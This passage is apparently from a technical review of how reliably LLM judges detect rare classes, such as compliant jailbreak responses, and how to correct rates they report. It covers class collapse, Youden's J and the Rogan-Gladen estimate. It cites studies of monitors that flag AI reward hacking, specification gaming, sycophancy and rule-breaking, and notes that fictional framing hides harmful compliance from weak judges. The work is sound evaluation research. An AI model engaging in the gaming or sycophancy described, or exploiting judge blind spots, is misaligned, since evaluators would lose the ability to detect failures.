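Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were faulty. By the same arithmetic, at a 1% fault rate, about 6% of gpt-oss 120B's warnings would be real, compared with 40% or more for the smaller gpt-oss model, even though the smaller model has lower recall and paired discrimination.

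Such low prevalence is plausible. Of 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, the rule-based checks flagged nine, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. The recall figures may not apply to faults like these, because the experiment used single, artificial faults in short tasks on one simulated system.

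The paired design also shows when a judge is missing evidence. The judge flags the faulty and correct versions equally often until it receives the missing part of the record, and only then do the rates differ. More input doesn't always help, though. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, accuracy showed no trend, so a shortage of screenshots was probably not why their judges accepted failed runs.

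### Definitions learned in training

A judge may have all the evidence and a suitable label but apply its own definition of that label. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 judges, three of them built for safety classification. The judges labelled prompts safe or unsafe under a written policy on misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each prompt separately, so the researchers could change the policy and work out the new correct labels.

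Under one altered policy, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Under the other, even neutral information about the listed topics counted as unsafe, including a question about where to find self-harm resources. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average.

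Deleting the original policy made almost no difference to accuracy. This suggests that the judges had been using their own definition of "unsafe" from the start, which happened to fit the policy. Ordinary validation would not reveal the problem, because both definitions give nearly the same labels. The problem would appear only when an evaluator defined the rare class more broadly than the judge had learned to, and the judge passed the additional cases.

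Alloula and colleagues ran two experiments to rule out a general failure to follow instructions. In the first, they defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges labelled more than 95% of a set of sports and other harmless texts correctly. Under the same rule, the judges should have labelled every prompt in the multilingual set safe, including the truly harmful ones. Most managed this too, but a few, including both Claude models, were wrong on more than 15% of the prompts.

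In the second experiment, the researchers kept the altered safety policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, but their accuracy did not always improve. Balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1% when they judged prompts alone under the first altered policy. It fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when they judged prompts with responses under the second, which is about what a judge would get by always giving the same verdict.

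The judges made better use of new facts than of new definitions. For 194 English prompts that contained recent slang or referred to recent events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. If an explanation like this fixes the misses, the judge lacked knowledge. If the judge's verdicts barely change when the evaluator rewrites or deletes the definition, but do change when the evaluator gives the labels neutral names, the judge is more likely applying a definition it learned in training.

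### What a stronger model could fix

A stronger judge model can't make up for missing evidence, use a label that isn't in the rubric, or affect a release gate that doesn't use its scores. It may write more accurate notes about the faults it finds, but these help only if a person reads them or the system acts on them.

A stronger model may lean less towards accepting, but it can still miss failures when the runs are hard to judge. In Sun and colleagues' study, the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 89% of failed runs and accepted 91% of successful ones. On 284 especially hard runs, most of which had divided the human annotators, it caught only 70% of the failures. More reasoning helped the weakest judge by a few points and the strongest hardly at all.

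Other biases also shrink in more accurate judges without disappearing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested whether judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases, while more accurate MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%. The comparison covers eight judges on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about what causes the improvement.

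There is less reason to expect a stronger model to give up a definition it learned in training. Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between a judge's accuracy and how readily it followed an altered policy. GPT-5.2 was among the most compliant judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Specialised safety training may make the problem worse, since two of the three safety judges did poorly on the ball-sports test. An evaluator with an unusual definition should therefore test each candidate judge on cases where that definition and a conventional one give different labels.

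## What happens to rare-class recall when a stronger judge is used

A stronger judge may be better at recognising a rare class, or it may only flag more responses of every kind. Its overall agreement can also rise while it still misses the class. Suppose an evaluator wants to replace judge A, which caught 10 of the 50 unsafe responses in the running example and raised 10 false alarms. The table compares judge A with three possible replacements.

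| | Judge A | Detects more | Flags more readily | Agrees more, finds less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe responses flagged (of 50) | 10 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Safe responses flagged (of 950) | 10 | 10 | 295 | 0 |
| Recall | 20% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Youden's J | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 98% | 68% | 95.5% |

The judge that catches 40 unsafe responses is a clear improvement over judge A. The judge that catches 25 has more than twice judge A's recall, but it also flags 31% of the safe responses, so its Youden's J (recall minus the false-alarm rate) is the same as judge A's. The judge that catches 5 has half of judge A's recall but agrees with the human labels more often than judge A does, because it raises no false alarms. J is only a rough guide here, since it can shift somewhat when a judge merely becomes stricter or more lenient.

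Experiments in which several judges label the same responses have produced all three results.

### Eight judges and the same jailbreak responses

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared judges on responses to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The study combined 100 harmful requests with nine published attack styles and collected 900 responses from each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B (set A) and Gemma 3 12B (set B). Eight judges from five organisations received the same rubric and had to label each response with a single word: refuse, evasive, comply or gibberish. "Comply" meant the response gave the harmful information in a specific, usable form. "Evasive" meant it neither refused nor gave any harmful detail.

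Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the eight judges, supplied the reference labels, each decided by a majority of three votes. It labelled 644 of the responses in set B "refuse", 121 "evasive", 128 "comply" and 7 "gibberish", so a judge that always answered "refuse" would have agreed with it on 71.6% of them. The table shows how the other seven judges labelled the 128 "comply" responses.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Kept as comply | Moved to evasive | Moved to refuse | Other responses labelled comply |
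|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 0 | 96 | 32 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.7% | 5 | 121 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 42 | 79 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.0% | 60 | 61 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.4% | 117 | 11 | 0 | 62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 121 | 7 | 0 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 119 | 6 | 3 | 45 |

Llama 3.1 8B never used the label "comply", yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses. Its kappa was 0.45 because it still separated most refusals from the other responses. An evaluator relying on this judge would have reported that none of the 900 jailbreak attempts succeeded.

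Gemma 2 9B mislabeled 123 compliant responses, and it labeled 121 of them "evasive", the nearest label. This is class collapse, in which a judge almost stops using one label and moves its items into another. A judge making random errors would have spread the responses over the other labels.

Agreement with the reference was a poor guide to how many compliant responses a judge kept. Qwen3 8B agreed almost as often as Claude Opus 5 but kept 42 compliant responses to Opus's 117. Llama 3.3 70B agreed more often than Opus but kept about half as many.

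Bin Safi repeated the test with more judges on 900 responses to new requests (set C) and 900 responses from another model, Phi-4-mini (set D). The next table shows how many compliant responses each judge kept, with a dash where the paper gives no count.

| Judge | Set A (of 152) | Set B (of 128) | Set C (of 101) | Set D (of 41) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
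| Gemma 2 9B | 14 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 42 | 25 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | – | – | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 60 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 143 | 117 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | – | – | 98 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 151 | 119 | 98 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 149 | 121 | 101 | 40 |

In set D, where compliant responses were rarest, the judge with higher agreement had much lower recall. A version of gpt-oss trained for safety classification kept all 41 compliant responses and agreed with the reference on 84.8% of responses overall. Llama 3.1 8B kept only two of the 41 but agreed on 87.0% overall.

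Chance does not explain the collapse. When Bin Safi sampled three votes from each of the three original small judges on sets A and B, their "comply" counts changed by at most three.

### Why compliant responses looked evasive

The rubric described evasive responses as ones that drift into fiction, role-play, general overviews or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. Several attack styles involve asking for the answer in one of those forms, so a response can look evasive and still contain the harmful information. The rubric also required judges to go by substance, not form. Bin Safi's explanation is that the small judges, which had to answer in one word, went by form anyway.

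The results for individual attack styles fit this. In set A, 26 of the compliant responses came from attacks that used a fictional frame. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B kept none of them, while gpt-oss-20b kept all of them. Qwen3 8B lost most of the compliant responses overall, but kept 8 of 10 where the attack did not give the answer a misleading form.

Llama 3.3 70B, a middle case, kept 40 of 45 compliant responses that resembled historical accounts but only 2 of the 26 with a fictional frame. Its 61% recall on set A combines these two very different rates. A stronger judge can therefore recover most of a class while still missing nearly all of one kind of response within it.

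Bin Safi has not tested the explanation directly, which would require changing the judges' prompt. The judges that avoided collapse were either larger or wrote out reasoning before choosing a label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning. The experiment also didn't include small judges trained for this task, small judges told to reason first, or a rubric without an "evasive" label. In earlier work that Bin Safi cites, specially trained 7B safety judges did as well as GPT-4.

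### Size as a measure of strength

An earlier version of Bin Safi's analysis ordered the judges by size, but Bin Safi has since retracted that ordering. The two gpt-oss models come from the same release and have 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. The smaller model kept two more compliant responses than the larger one in set A and two fewer in set B.

That pair shows that an evaluator can't infer a judge's recall from its parameter count, but it is weaker evidence that size makes no difference. Both models kept more than 90% of the compliant responses, so the larger one had little room to do better, and both use only a small part of their parameters for each word (3.6 billion and 5.1 billion). The number of compliant responses kept rose from 8 with Llama 3.1 8B to 92 with Llama 3.3 70B in set A, and from 0 to 60 in set B, though these models come from different releases by the same developer.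 Ghafouri's larger judges also did better in two model families.

Jain and colleagues found that Elo ratings, another measure of strength, also did not predict which judges would catch invalid feedback.

### Checking how often each label appears

Counting how often a judge assigns each label makes it easy to spot a label it never uses. For Llama 3.1 8B on set B, the counts were 720 "refuse", 180 "evasive" and no "comply", which should prompt an evaluator to read some of the "evasive" responses. This check takes little effort and needs no human labels.

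When several judges have labelled the same responses, Bin Safi proposes a rule for comparing their counts:

- Leave out any judge whose agreement with the reference is no higher than a constant judge's.
- Among the rest, find the second-highest count for the label.
- Flag any judge that used the label at most a third as often.

The rule applies only if another judge gives the label to at least 10% of the responses. On set B, the second-highest count for "comply" was 164, so the limit was about 55. The rule flagged Llama 3.1 8B (0), Gemma 2 9B (8) and Qwen3 8B (51), but not Llama 3.3 70B (67).

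An earlier version of the rule compared each judge's count with the highest count from any judge. Bin Safi changed it because of models such as ALLaM-2-7B, which labelled 435 of the 900 responses in set A "comply" and agreed with the reference on only 40.7%. The earlier rule would have flagged Llama 3.3 70B because it used the label 110 times, fewer than 145, which is one third of 435.

The rule is good at detecting when a judge has nearly stopped using a label, but it misses partial losses. Llama 3.3 70B passed on set B despite failing to label 68 of the 128 compliant responses "comply". The 10% condition is a bigger limitation for rare classes. No judge used "comply" for more than 8.6% of set D, so the rule could not be applied there, even though the three small judges each missed between 31 and 39 of the 41 compliant responses. An evaluator could lower the condition, but small counts vary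 more by chance.

The counts should also include abstentions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, one judge, Fanar, abstained on a disproportionate share of the violating responses because of its safety filter.

### When the reference misses cases too

Bin Safi's reference judge is a model, and it also appears to have missed many compliant responses. Four people labelled 99 responses from set A and 89 from set B, using a slightly different scheme with six labels. Weighted to represent the full sets, the compliance rates from their labels were 27.1% in set A and 28.2% in set B, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from the reference judge on the same responses. The weighting leaves the equivalent of only 59 and 33 responses, so the 95% intervals for the human rates are wide (22% to 32% and 19% to 41%), but both lie above the reference judge's rates.

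Many of the stronger judges' additional "comply" labels may therefore be correct. On the human-labelled samples, Claude Opus 5 put compliance at 25.4% and 23.2%, closer to the human figures than the reference was. In set B, Opus and gpt-oss-120b both gave "comply" to the same 35 responses that the reference had labelled evasive. Each of those labels lowers the judges' agreement with the reference, so this scoring understates the accuracy of a judge that correctly labels cases the reference missed.

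People did not find the boundary easy to judge either. Two annotators agreed on 85% of a shared sample from set A and 79% of one from set B. For responses labeled evasive in the reference, human labels matched less than half of the time. This difficulty does not excuse the small judges' results, because Llama 3.1 8B found no compliant responses in the same samples.

### Higher agreement without the middle label

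The stronger judges in Bin Safi's study recovered most of the missing class. Reynolds found a judge that scored well above the others and still missed a class completely.

The original judge in that study, GLM-4.7-Flash, had two advantages that judges do not normally have. It was one of the three tested models, so it graded 18 of its own outputs, and its prompt included the expected behaviour for each test item. Reynolds therefore had three judges label the same 54 outputs, once with the expected behaviour in the prompt and once without it. Two of the judges had not produced any of the outputs.

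| Judge | Expected behaviour | Agreement on task success | Agreement on policy | Noncompliant found (of 7) | Partial successes found (of 11) | Times "partial" used |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | shown | 66.7% | 88.9% | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | withheld | 63.0% | 87.0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | shown | 64.8% | 72.2% | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | withheld | 66.7% | 70.4% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
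| Mistral Small 24B | shown | 77.8% | 92.6% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | withheld | 75.9% | 75.9% | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant judge | | 66.7% | 85.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On policy compliance, Mistral Small looks like a real improvement over Mistral 7B when given the expected behaviour. It found 6 of the 7 noncompliant outputs and mislabelled only 3 of the other 47. Mistral 7B found 5 of the 7 but mislabelled 13 of the other 47, so its agreement was lower than a constant judge's.

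On task success, Mistral Small beat the constant judge by 11 points without ever using the label "partial". Of the 54 outputs, 43 were full successes or failures, so a judge that never uses "partial" can match Reynolds on at most 79.6%. Mistral Small matched Reynolds on 42 of those 43 and was wrong about all 11 partial successes.

GLM-4.7-Flash also failed on the "partial" class, but counting its labels would not reveal this. When shown the expected behaviour, it labelled seven outputs "partial", and Reynolds had labelled all seven something else. It gave full marks to 10 of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had labelled "partial".

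These numbers are small and less informative than they look, because the 54 outputs are three models' answers to only 18 items. GLM's recall of 3 out of 7 on noncompliant outputs comes from a single item, on which all three models broke the policy. Reynolds allowed for this by resampling whole items instead of separate outputs. The 95% interval for GLM's kappa then ran from −0.10 to 0.54 on task success and from −0.04 to 0.81 on policy compliance, so the data don't show that GLM did better than a constant judge on either.

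The expected behaviour may have helped the judges, but its effect is also uncertain. Without it, Mistral Small's agreement on policy fell by 16.7 points. This is probably an overestimate, because it was the largest of three noisy estimates, one per judge. Reynolds fitted a model that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which reduced the estimated drop to 9.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 25.7. The average drop across the three judges was 5.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

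Reynolds wrote the test items, the expected behaviours and all the reference labels. Someone else might draw the line between partial and full success differently, which would change the recall figures. The three judges also differ in size, developer and whether they graded their own outputs, so size alone may not explain the better result on policy. Still, no judge found more than two of the 11 partial successes in either condition.

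### More catches and more false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models could recognise misbehaviour in other models' responses. Its 3,010 responses come in pairs, one misbehaving and one benign for each task. Some misbehaving responses break safety or permission rules. Others show sycophancy, where a hint in the prompt leads the model to abandon a correct answer, or specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored.

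The judges missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, which Yang and colleagues call a systematic trade-off. The correlation between the two rates was −0.54, which accounts for only about 29% of the variation, so the judges also differed in how well they could tell misbehaviour from other responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, missed slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 and also raised fewer false alarms.

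The trade-off is clearer when the model stays the same and the prompt changes. The table compares prompting the judge for a verdict alone with prompting it to quote evidence of misbehaviour as well.

| Judge | Recall, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | J | Recall, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 32% | 0.32 | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
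| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 41% | 0.42 | 87% | 53% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 36% | 0.49 | 93% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70% | 39% | 0.31 | 80% | 36% | 0.44 |

Asking for evidence raised recall for all four judges. For three of them, the false-alarm rate rose by more than recall did, so they flagged more behaviour but were worse at telling misbehaviour from benign behaviour. Only Qwen3 14B improved on both counts.

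Training a judge can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on insecure and secure code, and it reached a recall of 99.7% on that task with a false-alarm rate of 3%. On specification gaming in code, its recall fell from 57% to 10%, but its false-alarm rate also fell, from 47% to 1%, so J barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.09. The judge could barely recognise this behaviour even before training, and its recall fell because it flagged fewer samples overall. Training on sycophancy examples instead raised recall on specification gaming in code to 85%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 79%, leaving J at 0.06.

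A weaker judge can have higher recall than a stronger one. Mohammadi's 8B judge caught more faults than the 14B judge, but only because it flagged nearly every run as faulty.

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, found a similar case in a working system that turns questions into database queries and uses a judge to check whether each query answers its question. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, 42 as faulty and 192 as sound. The existing judge, GPT-4o mini, flagged 36 of the faulty queries and 148 of the sound ones. The newer GPT-5.4 mini flagged 27 of the faulty queries and only 9 of the sound ones. Its recall was lower, but it agreed more with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.63 against 0.04. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o mini because most of the sample came from queries it had flagged,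 which inflates both its recall and its false-positive rate.

Judges that give scores can differ in strictness even when they share a cut-off. *RH-Detect* (2026) had models rate transcripts from 0 to 100 for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. With a cut-off of 50, the false-alarm rate was 2.2% for a Gemini model and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, whose scores for harmless transcripts covered the whole range. A comparison of the two judges' recall at that cut-off would mostly reflect how readily each one flags transcripts.

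### More reasoning, same misses

Giving a judge more time to reason is another way to make it stronger. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured accuracy and leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted something it should have rejected. At low reasoning effort, the judges made 644 mistakes, of which 66.9% were lenient. At the default effort, they made 623, of which 69.2% were lenient. Both percentages correspond to 431 lenient mistakes, so the net reduction of 21 mistakes came entirely from fewer wrong rejections.

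Two judges in the same study had almost the same accuracy but very different leniency. GLM-5.3 made 59 mistakes at the default effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 63. About 51 of GLM's mistakes were lenient, meaning it accepted a response it should have rejected, compared with 34 of Haiku's. If the responses to reject are the rare class, Haiku misses a third fewer of them, but an evaluator who chose by accuracy would pick GLM.

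### Judges and physicians on HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses a judge to decide whether answers to health questions meet criteria written by physicians. For testing judges, OpenAI also published a set of 29,511 such decisions, each labelled by two to five physicians. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original judge, scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 on this set, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.698. Physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another in the same way.

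In these results, the two judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. But macro-F1 averages the two classes, so it doesn't show whether a judge does worse on "met" or "not met". The two judges do seem to differ. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench than in OpenAI's published results, which used GPT-4.1 as judge. On the full benchmark and its hard subset, the model scored higher with Gemma.

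The physicians disagree with each other in about 22.5% of cases, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that this limits the F1 any judge can reach. A stronger judge could do considerably better on the clear cases of a rare class with little change in its overall score.

Whether judges match physicians also depends on the sample. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, includes 52 cases that overlap with OpenAI's test set. On those cases, the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728.

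Stronger judges may also repeat a weaker one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one cheap judge made on HealthBench. Three general language models gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts on these items, about twice the baseline of 27.5%. The models may share a weakness, or some of the reference labels may be wrong. In either case, sending a cheap judge's decisions to a stronger one for review would leave many of these errors uncorrected.

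### Judges from late 2026

Results for the most recent judges are also mixed. Liu and colleagues had four judges check the reference answers in part of BIRD, a public benchmark of database queries. Together, the judges flagged 65 of 106 expert-written queries, and two of the researchers found real faults in 27 of those 65. Qwen3.6 27B caught 23 of the 27, GPT-5.4 mini 20, Claude Opus 4.7 19 and GPT-4o mini 13. Qwen and Opus both wrongly flagged 7.5% of queries, so the smaller open model did slightly better than the frontier one, though by only four faults. Nobody checked the unflagged queries for faults, so every judge's true recall may be lower.

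*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested judges on 35 coding agents' attempts to fix 250 software problems. Each judge was given the problem description and the proposed fix, and its verdict was compared with whether the fix passed the project's tests. Failed fixes were common rather than rare, but the task of catching them is the same. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol caught 60% of the failed fixes, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each caught 34%. GPT-6 Sol also wrongly rejected 22% of the good fixes, compared with 13% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Recall rose by more than wrong rejections did, so GPT-6 Sol was better at telling good fixes from bad ones, as well as more likely to reject fixes overall.

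All three judges also accepted failed fixes more often when more capable agents had written them, even on the same problems. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failures and 69% of another's. Evaluators who upgrade the judge and test stronger models at the same time may therefore see little improvement in recall. Some of the failed fixes may be good, since a separate model disputed the test result for 23% of those that most judges had accepted. When Li adjusted for this, GPT-6 Sol's average acceptance rate for failed fixes fell only from 36.7% to 34.3%.

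On customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol did much worse. It caught 93% of the failed conversations but rejected 79% of the successful ones, which gives a J of 0.14. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash both had a J of 0.24, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.47.

This is partly because GPT-6 Sol applied a rule that the reference leaves out. Under the test's company policy, an agent should not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two tested agents, did this in every conversation, but the reference checks only whether the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of that agent's successful conversations and cited the rule in about a third of its explanations. Those rejections may well be correct under the policy, even though the reference counts them as false alarms.

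## How missed cases distort the reported rate, and when it can be corrected

Many evaluations publish the share of a model's responses that the judge flagged. In the running example, 5% of responses are unsafe. With Judge A, the published rate would be 2%, because it misses 40 unsafe responses and raises only 10 false alarms. With Judge B, the rate would be 9%, because it misses 5 unsafe responses and raises 45 false alarms.

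Misses lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it, so the two can cancel. Lee and colleagues show that this happens when the true rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Judge A's errors cancel at a true rate of 1.3%, and the judge understates any higher rate. Judge B's errors cancel at 32%, so it overstates the rate of any behaviour rarer than that, even though it wrongly flags fewer than 5% of safe responses.

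### Four judges, four reported rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges on 596 responses to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority label was the reference. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general models with a short prompt. Gao's figures imply that 45.3% of the responses were harmful, and that the judges would have reported these rates:

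| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Gao recommends publishing the reported rate multiplied by the judge's precision, as in the last column. This corrects for false alarms but not for misses. It works for the classifier, which misses very little. For the other three judges, it moves the reported rate further from the true rate, and Gao notes that it can't fix low and unstable recall. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have raised that recall.

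The correction would also fail for the classifier if harmful responses were rare. The classifier flags about 16% of harmless responses, so at a true rate of 5% it would report 20%. Multiplying by the precision from Gao's sample would give 17%, still more than three times the true rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

A full correction needs both of the judge's error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published one in 1978 for disease screening. It solves the equation for the measured rate, given earlier, for the true rate:

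true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For judge A this is (0.02 − 0.0105) ÷ (0.20 − 0.0105), and for judge B it is (0.09 − 0.0474) ÷ (0.90 − 0.0474). Both come to 5%. The match is exact because the error rates come from the same 1,000 responses. In practice, an evaluator estimates the error rates on a validation sample and applies them to other responses.

Dividing by recall minus the false-alarm rate (Youden's J) also magnifies random variation. The variance of the measured rate is multiplied by 1/J², which is about 28 for judge A and 1.4 for judge B. That is before counting any uncertainty in the error rates themselves. Lee and colleagues use a variance formula that includes it:

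variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/S + t² × r(1 − r)/U] ÷ (r − f)²

Here *m* is the measured rate, *t* the true rate, *r* recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. The judge labels *n* new responses, and the validation sample contains *S* safe and *U* unsafe ones.

Suppose the two judges label 10,000 new responses and again report 2% and 9%, and the evaluator estimates their error rates from the original 1,000. The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0.1% to 8.7% for judge A and from 3.3% to 6.8% for judge B. An interval around judge A's uncorrected rate would be much narrower, 1.7% to 2.3%, but would exclude the true rate. Collecting more judge labels would barely narrow judge A's corrected interval, because about 90% of the variance comes from estimating the error rates.

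The recommended interval adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. This matters when the validation sample has few rare cases. If a judge caught all five unsafe responses in a sample, the plain formula would treat its recall as 100% with no uncertainty, while the adjusted formula would use six out of seven.

### Classes that can't be recovered

For the constant judge, the estimate is zero divided by zero. This judge reports 0% whatever the true rate is, so its labels contain no information that could be used to correct the reported rate.

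The same problem arises with several classes. Lee and colleagues extend the correction by inverting the confusion matrix, but the matrix can't be inverted if the judge never uses one of the labels. For example, the judge that labeled all 30 partial successes as failures would report 60% successes and 40% failures. It would report the same if there were no partial successes, or if all of the "failures" were partial successes. The evaluator would need human labels or a different judge to tell these cases apart.

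Correction can also fail to improve estimates for rare labels that the judge does use. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six review grades and estimated the confusion matrix from 200 labelled examples. The true number of "strong accept" papers was 50. The uncorrected estimate averaged 43.2 and the corrected one 57.0, which is no closer. Correction did help with the other rare grade, "strong reject", moving the average from 39.8 to 53.7, where the true number was also 50. These averages are uncertain because they come from only ten repetitions.

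### When human labels alone are better

The evaluator in the example already has 1,000 human labels. If those responses are a random sample of what the model produces, the 50 unsafe ones give an estimated unsafe rate of 5%, with an interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. This interval is narrower than the corrected interval from either judge, even though each judge labelled ten times as many responses.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate would be more precise than an estimate from the human calibration labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on both classes and can label unlimited responses, it must be at least 85.4% accurate when the true rate is 50%. The same formula gives minimums of 95.8% at a true rate of 5% and 99.0% at 1%. Judge B falls short at a true rate of 5%, because with its recall of 90% it would need a false-alarm rate below about 3.4%, and its actual rate is 4.7%.

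On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

An evaluator can use both sets of labels through prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human estimate and adjusts it by comparing the judge's flagging rate on the new responses with its rate on the human-labelled ones. If the judge flags a larger share of the new responses, the estimate goes up. The size of the adjustment also depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, so a poor judge has little influence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this method has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples.

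The size of the benefit follows from a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). With unlimited judge labels, a well-tuned version of the method reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the phi coefficient, which is 9% for judge A and 42% for judge B. The table gives the standard errors with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

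| Method | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.35 points | 0.87 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.69 points | 0.69 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.66 points | 0.54 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate still has the advantage of working when unsafe responses are more or less common in the validation sample than in the new responses, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% in the new data and between 25% and 75% in the validation data. Of the five estimates they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. This makes it useful when the human labels come from an older collection or from a sample with extra unsafe responses.

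### Testing against a limit

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a failure rate is below a limit. If the limit is 3%, Judge A's uncorrected 2% would pass a model whose true rate is 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Noisy but Valid* by converting the limit into the rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. They then subtract a margin from that rate for uncertainty in the measured rate and the judge's error rates.

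For a limit of 8%, and with the same numbers of labels as before, the judges would give these results:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate the judge would report at the limit | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| Cut-off after subtracting the margin | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| Rate the judge reports | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Result | Not shown to be below 8% | Below 8% |

The margin caps the chance of approving a model that fails too often, for instance at 5%. But the guarantee is approximate, and the possible error grows when there are few labelled failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. Their main simulation used a limit of 25% and 100 human labels. If 1% of responses were failures, a sample of 100 would contain about one, far too few to estimate recall.

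Feng and colleagues also derive a condition under which the judge-based test detects a safe model more reliably than a test using human labels alone. Judge B does not meet it in this example. In their experiments, prediction-powered tests usually did better than their own, but a test given the judge's exact error rates did better still. They argue that their method is still useful because it shows how the judge's errors affect the result.

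### Bounding the error rates

Shen and colleagues try to get closer to that ideal by ruling out implausible error rates. They use the human and judge labels to estimate the failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate together, but restrict recall and the false-alarm rate to ranges based on the human labels. For example, Judge A caught 10 of 50 failures, so their default setting would restrict its recall to roughly 15% to 28%.

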